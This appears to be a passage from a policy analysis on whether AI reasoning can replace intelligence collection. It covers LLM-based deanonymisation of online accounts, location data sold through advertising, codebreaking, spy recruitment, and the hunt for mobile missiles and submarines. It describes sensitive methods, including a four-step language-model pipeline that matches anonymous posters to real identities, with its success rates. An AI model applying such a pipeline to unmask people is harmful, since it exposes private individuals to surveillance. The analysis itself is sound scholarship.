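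The researchers then built a four-step system. A language model summarises the revealing details in a person's posts, such as jobs, cities and hobbies. A search program finds the 100 most similar profiles in a large pool. A second model picks the most likely match, and a third checks that choice and assigns it a confidence level. The table shows how results varied with the material.

| Task | People sought | Precision | Recall |
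|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 | 90% | 67% |
| Name scientists from partly redacted interviews | 33 | about 82% | about 27% |
| Match LinkedIn pages to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 99% | 45% |
| Match people across film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |

The third row is good evidence for the objection. The search program alone achieved 4.4 percent recall at 99 percent precision. Adding the models that weigh up the candidates raised recall to 45 percent with the same posts and pool of accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent. Better analysis therefore produced about ten times as many identifications without any new collection.

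However, Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main gain is lower cost. The people in the first and third tests had chosen to link their accounts to their names, and had probably been careless about other details too. The scientists are a more realistic case, but the researchers had to judge those matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

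The last three tests of the system's usefulness to a spy agency would be size, rarity and caution, and rarity is the hardest. In the matching tests above, every person sought had an account in the pool, but most real searches would involve people who have no match. The paper gives the effect on precision as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is how often it names a match for someone who has none. The researchers estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the system could find 9 percent of the matches with 90 percent precision.

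That estimate depends on a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a service compares a million anonymous accounts with what it knows about a rival's missile engineers, and 100 of the accounts belong to them. If it found 9 percent of them, it would identify nine engineers. To do so with 90 percent precision, it could misidentify only one of the other accounts, or about one in a million. The experiment included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the service would get about 200 false names along with the nine real ones, and it would have to collect more information to tell them apart.

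### Locations for sale

Intelligence services can also buy data produced by phones. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes Webloc, a surveillance system that the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies built and the American firm Penlink now sells. According to documents from 2021 to 2025, it gives customers constantly updated records from up to 500 million mobile devices, going back up to three years. Its customers include the US military, US immigration enforcement, Hungary's domestic intelligence service and the police in El Salvador.

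The records come from advertising. When someone opens an app that shows adverts, an automated auction decides which advert to display. In less than a second, the auction sends data about the user to dozens or hundreds of firms. This happens to an average European a few hundred times a day. Surveillance companies can take part in the auctions or buy the data from firms that do. Other records come from tracking software that app makers build into games, weather apps and dating apps.

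Each record contains a time, often a location, and a code that identifies the phone. The code doesn't name the owner, but Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of phone records. If a phone spends its nights at one address and its days at a missile factory, its owner probably lives at that address and works at the factory.

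Much of the location data is wrong. When a phone does not share its exact position, brokers may guess the city from its internet address. A service can still find a particular phone in flawed data, and Citizen Lab argues that targeted surveillance would work even if 90 percent of the data were flawed, as long as the target's phone is in the set. But a false location for that phone would still mislead the service, and errors would also matter if it wanted to know whether a division had left its barracks.

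A newer product shows how combining such records can replace interception. The advertising trade publication PPC Land summarises a May 2026 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz into companies that track users of Starlink, the satellite internet service. Starlink does not run through national telephone networks, so the older way of tapping satellite calls does not work on it. The companies say they do not hack Starlink or intercept its traffic. They appear to use the advertising codes of phones that connect through a Starlink terminal to work out where the terminal is and who is using it.

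In a sales demonstration, one company's system displayed about a million terminals, updated every six minutes, and had reportedly identified details of the users or devices behind 200,000 of them. It showed one account with a Mexican phone number operating from Pakistan, with frequent trips to Iran. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the company was trying to impress a customer. If they are even roughly right, analysis has recovered information that an entire method of collection could no longer provide.

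But the phones still had to send out the data, and someone had to buy it. Buying data is a form of collection, and the fact that it is cheap doesn't improve the analysis. A service with an excellent AI model but no access to the advertising records would not have found the man in Pakistan.

### Breaking codes

Better reasoning could add most to collection by breaking encryption. Intelligence services can record encrypted messages they cannot read, and a successful attack on the encryption would make those recordings usable.

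Mulligan thinks it possible that AI, perhaps together with quantum computers, will undermine the mathematics on which encryption rests.

An intelligence service's gain would depend on the kind of cryptographic scheme it broke. Breaking a signature scheme would let it forge signatures but not read intercepted messages, because a signature proves who sent a message without hiding its contents.

To read encrypted messages, a service would have to break an encryption method such as RSA, which depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. RSA keys normally have at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one, according to the standard approximate formula for the best published method on ordinary computers.

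An AI that only ran the known method more efficiently would therefore gain little against current keys. It would have to discover a much better method, which is a problem of pure reasoning. If it succeeded, an intelligence service could read the old encrypted messages it had stored as well as new ones.

Spies often get around encryption without breaking the mathematics. Mulligan points out that AI could find mistakes in the way software uses encryption, or make fraudulent messages more convincing, so that someone gives an intruder access. An intruder on a general's computer can read a message before the software encrypts it. The objection is strongest here, because reasoning about a flaw in public software can give access to documents that nobody had collected. But the access lasts only until the owner repairs the flaw, and defenders can use similar models to look for flaws first.

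### Who leaves traces, and who can use them

The film forums show how much all these methods depend on what the target gives away. At 90 percent precision, the system of Lermen and colleagues found 3 percent of the Reddit users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Officials who guard secrets can therefore make themselves harder to find by giving away less. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had apparently not touched a phone for months, would not appear in advertising data, however good the software.

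In the border example, AI might find a conscript's photograph of a field kitchen, link it to his anonymous posts about cancelled leave, and identify his phone in the advertising records. That could reveal the third division days earlier than the call signs did. It would not reveal whether the president had signed the order to attack, unless someone who knew had been careless. A disciplined army could also make its soldiers hand in their phones, and would have good reason to if it were preparing a surprise.

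Rivals can buy the same data. Webloc's known customers range from a superpower's armed forces to small-town police, and the firms that track Starlink offer their products to governments in general. If two states buy the same records and run similar models on them, the state whose people leave fewer traces gets most of the gain. An open society, whose soldiers and officials use ordinary phones and apps, may therefore lose more from this market than it gains.

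Public data is also easy to falsify. The matching system relies on what people write about themselves, so a rival service could create an account with the career and habits of a real engineer and wait for someone to find it. It could also send soldiers' phones to a training ground while the soldiers went elsewhere. Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* that the US military's AI systems are "only as good as their inputs" and warns of synthetic deception. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has studied how some governments are making "counter-OSINT", or defence against intelligence from public sources, a permanent part of their security services.

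A false account can be useful even if it does not fool every check. If a service had to investigate 200 false engineers to find nine real ones, its rival could make the work much harder by adding a few hundred more false ones.

### Does AI make agents easier to recruit?

A service still needs people to supply what the data does not contain, and AI could help it find them. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could use methods like theirs to identify important employees and build relationships with them online. Tools for such approaches existed before current AI. Citizen Lab describes Lynx, a Cobwebs product that the company advertised in 2020 and 2021 as a way to create and manage "virtual agents", meaning fake people on social media.

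Mulligan expects AI to help with persuasion too. A case officer could give a model an agent's public posts and the reports of earlier meetings, and get advice on what to say, which objections to expect and how to dress. He notes that models already rival people at persuasion in some narrow experiments. But no one in those experiments was asked to risk prison for a foreign government, so they are weak evidence about recruiting spies.

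His own account also contains a reason for doubt. He treats a message as the sum of a part that reflects the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and the listener hears only the total. As AI makes the persuasive part stronger, a sensible listener should put less trust in messages from strangers. A scientist who receives ten equally well-written, flattering approaches a week may ignore the one from a real intelligence service.

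AI could also help check whether agents are honest. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and he expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose a service has 1,000 agents and 50 of them are inventing their reports. A test that is 98 percent accurate for both groups would catch 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag 19 honest agents. At 80 percent accuracy, it would catch 40 and wrongly flag 190. The service could still use the weaker test to choose whom to check more closely, but the result would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

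Fabricators will also have better tools. Making a convincing false photograph or document used to require an intelligence agency's help, but a dishonest official can now do it alone at home.

Surveillance probably does the most harm to recruiting. A case officer and an agent who never meet in public may still use the same hiding place a week apart, and cameras record both visits. Software can search the footage for that connection, which people could seldom do because there was so much of it. It can also detect when a suspected officer brushes against a stranger, identify the stranger by face and start tracking him.

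Mulligan illustrates the limits of this with a paper cup that has a memory card glued inside, which an officer drops in the street like litter. A security service can't investigate everyone who drops a cup, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a foreigner it already suspects. He therefore expects intelligence services to rely more on officers who have no visible link to an embassy. Such officers take longer to put in place, and one leaked list of names could do far more damage than it would have before.

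He concludes that agents will become more valuable, but they could also become scarcer. The countries with the most cameras and the strictest rules about phones are often the ones whose secrets are hardest to get from public or purchased data, so AI is likely to make recruiting harder where it is needed most. An official there who considers passing on a secret has to believe that the foreign service can keep him alive, and a well-written message does little to convince him.

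## Finding mobile missiles and submarines: sensor coverage against processing power

The crews who look after nuclear missiles try hard to leave no traces in public or purchased data. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on mobile launchers, large lorries that can leave their bases and hide. Both countries, like the United States, also keep missiles on submarines. If some of these weapons survived a surprise attack, the victim could use them to destroy the attacker's cities, which strategists call a second strike. A state that could locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once might hope to destroy them and escape retaliation.

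Hiding nuclear weapons matters more now because hardened silos protect them less. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, because missiles had become far more accurate.

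An attacker would need almost perfect knowledge of a rival's mobile weapons. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only 37 percent (0.99 to the hundredth power). Missing a submarine could be worse. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

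### What satellites can detect on land

Optical satellites take detailed photographs but need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build a picture from the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud.

Some radars can detect movement too, because a vehicle driving towards or away from the satellite changes the frequency of the echo. According to a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of military space radar, this method misses vehicles that drive across the radar's line of sight. It also has trouble with slow ones, because the satellite moves at about 15,000 miles an hour relative to the ground, so echoes from hills and buildings change frequency as well.

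A satellite in low orbit can observe a place for only minutes on each pass, and the place then goes unobserved until the next satellite arrives. The time between observations is called the revisit time. A mobile launcher can drive away during that time, unlike the fixed missile complexes that CORONA photographed, which were still there on its next pass.

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher on a road, and the next satellite arrives 30 minutes later. At 50 km/h, the launcher could be up to 25 km away in any direction, so the area to search is π × 25², or about 1,960 square km. With a 5-minute gap, the area is about 55 square km. The table gives the area for other gaps and for a faster launcher.

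| Time since last seen | Area at 50 km/h (square km) | Area at 80 km/h (square km) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,960 | 5,030 |
| 10 minutes | 218 | 559 |
| 5 minutes | 55 | 140 |
| 1 minute | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Doubling the number of satellites roughly halves the average gap in coverage, which cuts the area of this circle to a quarter. Perfect image recognition would not shrink the circle, because although it would pick out the launcher in any picture that clearly showed it, a satellite would still have to take that picture.

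Better reasoning can reduce how much of the circle is worth searching. A heavy launcher cannot cross a swamp or a weak bridge. If it could use only 5 percent of the ground within reach, the search area would fall from 1,960 square km to about 98, the same reduction as cutting the gap from 30 minutes to about 7. An AI that had studied maps, soil and past exercises might predict very well which ground a launcher could use.

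A superhuman AI could predict a missile launcher's route only if the driver had a pattern. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon discusses what even a superhuman machine could not do. One of his examples is predicting the decision of a general who tosses a coin in private. If a launcher commander draws lots among ten equally good shelters, the best possible forecast gives each shelter a 10 percent chance.

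### Letting one sensor direct another

Slow tasking enlarges the area that must be searched. Suppose an intercepted radio message places a launcher at a crossroads. If people take ten minutes to read the message, agree that it matters and redirect a satellite, the launcher could be anywhere within 218 square km. If software does all this in one minute, the area is about 2 square km, provided a suitable satellite is already within range.

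Such software would keep a running estimate of where each launcher might be. It would calculate which available sensor could reduce the uncertainty most, send the order, and update the estimate when the image came back. If a wide, blurred radar image showed a vehicle, the software might direct a sharper camera to check whether it was a launcher or a timber lorry. Superhuman analysis would be worth much more here if it also controlled sensor tasking.

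CBO modelled a similar chain against launchers in North Korea. An infrared satellite detects the flame of a missile launch, and people take 30 to 60 seconds to confirm it and pass on the location. Directing the radar satellites takes another 30 to 60 seconds. If the crew needs five minutes to pack up, the radar satellites have three to four minutes to find the launcher. Automation could give them another minute or two.

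That example applies to a war in which launchers fire repeatedly, as Iraq's did in 1991. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would need an earlier cue, such as a launcher leaving its garrison, because by the time the flame appears, at least one nuclear missile is already in the air.

A mobile missile's crew may help a rival find it. FPRI's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warheads with a separate crew for safety. All these people have to communicate, and a rival could intercept their messages or follow their vehicles with drones, satellites and hacked security cameras. Israel found Iran's leaders through their guards in much the same way.

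### How many satellites would be enough?

For its North Korean example, CBO estimated that 35 to 50 radar satellites would give a 95 percent chance of observing the launcher's location within three to four minutes. The number needed depended partly on how well software could separate moving vehicles from the background, and better signal processing reduced it by about ten.

Processing made a much greater difference with slow vehicles. With nine satellites carrying the smaller of CBO's two radars, the average wait to detect a vehicle moving at 18 km/h in North Korea was 151 minutes under cautious assumptions about the software, but 8 minutes under optimistic ones. In the cautious case, the radar echoes often reached the satellite, but the software could not tell the vehicle from the ground. An AI that could do so would help as much as many extra satellites.

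This gain is limited, because software cannot process an echo that no satellite received. Even under the most favourable assumptions, nine satellites with the smaller radar could observe a vehicle moving at 36 km/h for only 17 to 30 percent of the time, depending on latitude. Twenty-one such satellites could observe it for 40 to 67 percent of the time. Larger radars also helped, but like extra satellites, they improve collection. Power also limited collection, since the batteries in CBO's designs could run the radar for only 30 minutes of each 105-minute orbit.

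Following a launcher is harder than finding it once. CBO's source recommended looking at a single launcher every 10 seconds, because the launcher can stop, turn or mix with other traffic. At that rate, one of the smaller radars could cover about 7,000 square km, less than a thousandth of China. On average, the radar would lose the vehicle among similar ones after one to four minutes. CBO's tracking model assumed that vehicles move at random, but CBO noted that they don't and that better software could make use of this.

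A later estimate is less encouraging for the side searching for missiles. MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), simulated attacks on the mobile missiles of stronger and weaker rivals. In the simulations, tracking the missiles took 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found several cheap countermeasures, some of which states already had.

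Fifty satellites is no longer a large number. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched more than 50 small radar satellites by mid-2025. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, though it does not say how many carry radar. These totals have probably grown since. They suggest that the number of satellites is becoming less of an obstacle than their power, antennas and what the hider does in response. They do not show that anyone can now track launchers, because ICEYE's antennas are a small fraction of the size CBO assumed, and a satellite that takes sharp still pictures may be poor at detecting slow vehicles.

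### What a submarine gives away

Radio waves and light hardly penetrate seawater, so a satellite cannot photograph a submarine at depth. Sound travels much further. Passive sonar uses a set of underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a nuclear submarine's propeller and of the machinery that turns its reactor's heat into motion.

Stefanick (2025) reviews the other traces that submarines leave in *Undersea nuclear forces*. A missile submarine is a steel vessel about 170 metres long, so it distorts the earth's magnetic field, but sensors can detect this only at short range. It also leaves a turbulent wake. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the effects of submarines on the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that this works reliably against a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

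Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, and can move off.

Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic.

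Navies must also identify the submarines they detect. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish nuclear-missile submarines from other kinds. Navies deal with such uncertainty by using Bayesian search. A computer generates many paths the submarine might have taken and gives each a weight. A faint sound raises the weight of paths that pass near it, and an hour of hearing nothing lowers the weight of paths through the area being monitored. AI could simulate more realistic paths and include more kinds of evidence, but without new signals the estimate of the submarine's position would spread out as it moved, like the circle around a launcher.

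### Could better processing extend the range of sonar?

In open water near the source, the strength of a sound falls roughly with the square of the distance. Software that could recognise a signal a quarter as strong would therefore double the detection range, but making the submarine four times quieter would cancel that gain.

A simple search shows what doubling the range would be worth. Suppose each underwater drone travels at 10 km/h and detects any submarine within 10 km on either side. It sweeps 200 square km an hour. If drones search at random for a moving submarine, the chance of finding it is

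P = 1 − e^(−C)

where C is the total area swept divided by the area of ocean. A thousand drones would take 100 hours to sweep an area equal to 20 million square km of ocean, which gives C = 1 and a 63 percent chance of success. Three times as long gives 95 percent. The chance never reaches 100, because the submarine may move into water that the drones have already searched. Doubling the detection range would halve the time, so better software would be worth another thousand drones. But if the range against a very quiet submarine were only 1 km, the same search would need 10,000 drones.

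The example leaves out false alarms. Searching a noisy ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a million means one false alarm an hour. If the navy makes the software more sensitive and the rate rises to one in 10,000, it gets 100 an hour, and it may have to send an aircraft or ship to check each one. AI could improve this trade-off by learning to recognise whales, waves and merchant ships.

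Stefanick thinks such gains will be too small to make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. A navy can make faint signals easier to detect by using a longer line of microphones or listening for longer. But the ocean distorts sound as it travels, so signals that started out regular arrive out of step, and beyond some point more microphones or more time add little. This distortion limits the information that reaches the sensor, so a better algorithm cannot remove the limit.

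The most recent assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Sanchez examined new technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will change how sound travels underwater, and so how well submarines can hide.

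Geography can help a searcher more than software. Satellites can watch submarines in port, and Russian and Chinese ports are close to US allies. American submarines therefore have a chance to follow missile submarines as they leave. Russia and China respond by keeping their missile submarines near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten anything that follows. American submarines, by contrast, can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean.

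### The case that hiding is becoming harder

Lieber and Press argue that, because of better sensors, mobility no longer guarantees a weapon's survival. In 1991 the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and interception, and can process the results and send them to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. They think strong states should be able to protect their weapons, but expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

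They also point out that, at times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. According to Winter-Levy, this was possible partly because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The example shows that a navy's submarines can become trackable without the navy realising it, but the signals in this case were unusually strong.

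Gottemoeller (2021), a former US arms control negotiator, puts more weight on processing. She argues that sensors everywhere, combined with big-data analysis, could let adversaries reliably detect even mobile missiles and submarines. This is plausible for mobile launchers, because states already have many images of them, some from public parades, and analysts cannot examine every satellite image that might show one. CBO calculated that 21 radar satellites could image about 130,000 sites a day, far more than people could examine closely.

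A newer argument is that AI could help an attacker overcome the shortage of collection by building more collectors. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains that the necessary satellites and missile defences use known technology but are too expensive or slow to build. It argues that AI could do most of the design and engineering and cut the cost of each satellite by orders of magnitude.

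Pimpale also thinks the attacker could avoid much of the search by striking without warning. In peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. It would still need excellent missile defence in case it missed a submarine. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If one surviving submarine fired 20 missiles and the defence used two interceptors against each, about four missiles would get through on average, even if none carried decoys.

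Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates it would take two to five years after a state gained a large enough lead. AI already does a lot of software work, so the design stage could come sooner. Factories, rocket launches and tests would take longer. A rival would see the satellites going up but might not know what they were for. Pimpale suggests an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as data centres.

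### Why sceptics doubt that AI would be enough

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that AI could make searches faster and narrower. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asks what a president would do if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president could not test the report without starting a war. The system's average accuracy in past exercises would not show whether the report was right either, because China would behave differently in a crisis and might have prepared surprises.

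Fearon also argues that a disarming strike has thousands of steps that must all work at the same time, and that nobody can rehearse the whole thing. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Real plans have backups, so this figure is too low, but planners would also need tests to estimate reliably how well the backups would work.

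RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues that combining reports from many sensors may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. Suppose three sensors each report ten vehicles, and a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are 3.6 million ways to match the first two lists, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. Known methods can quickly find the best match between two lists, but no known method can do so for every large case with three or more.

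This argument is weaker than it sounds, because AI rarely needs the perfect answer to a hard problem, and many real cases are easier than the worst ones. But a disarming strike leaves very little room for error, and the hider can multiply the combinations to check by adding vehicles, making them more alike and creating more misleading signals.

### How the hider can reply

Many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions putting netting over roads and building decoys that look and move like launchers. Drivers can also go faster. Raising the speed from 50 to 80 km/h makes the search area more than two and a half times as large, as the table above shows. In wartime, a state could also attack the satellites.

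Good recognition software reduces the value of decoys but does not remove it. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. An AI that dismissed 90 percent of the decoys would cut the list of targets from 1,000 to about 190. If it also wrongly dismissed 2 percent of the launchers, two would survive. The attacker could set the AI to dismiss fewer objects, but would then have to strike more decoys. If a decoy produced the same picture, heat and radar echo as a launcher, no analysis of those signals could tell them apart.

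A convincing decoy is difficult to make because it has to look real on several kinds of sensor at once, leave tracks of the right depth and have a realistic guard force. An AI that compares all these signs may catch a cheap decoy that looks real on camera, so better analysis makes hiding more expensive.

Emission control means giving off fewer signals. Crews can leave their phones behind, use buried cables or couriers, and keep their radios silent. A submarine can receive orders without transmitting. But silence has drawbacks on land, because guards, drivers and warhead crews who cannot talk to each other are more likely to make mistakes, and a government may want regular confirmation that it still controls its weapons.

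A hider can also corrupt what the finder's AI learns through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the model's training material. Winter-Levy describes how a state could alter its missile tests if it knew that a rival was recording them to train missile-defence software. A state could also parade launchers with features that it removes before they go on patrol. Hickey (2024) observes in *The GPT Dilemma* that false information could make commanders less confident about where an enemy's missiles are, but that AI may also be better at finding the relevant facts, so the overall effect is uncertain.

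AI helps with deception as well as detection. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes fake images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that change their sound to imitate a missile submarine. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar echo of real weapons. A state could improve its decoys by testing them on its own recognition model, although the rival's model might rely on different features.

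Much of this contest depends on timing. Netting and decoys take weeks or months to prepare, and quieter submarines take years. A finder that made a sudden, secret breakthrough might have an advantage until the hider noticed. Stefanick still expects new underwater technology to help the hider more, because a navy can install sensors and drones more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean.

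Rivals may react to what they believe an AI can do long before it could find every missile and submarine. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missiles, and warned of larger arsenals and more dangerous crises. A government that feared for its launchers would want to send them out of their garrisons early in a crisis. That would make them harder to find, but the other side could mistake the move for preparation to attack.
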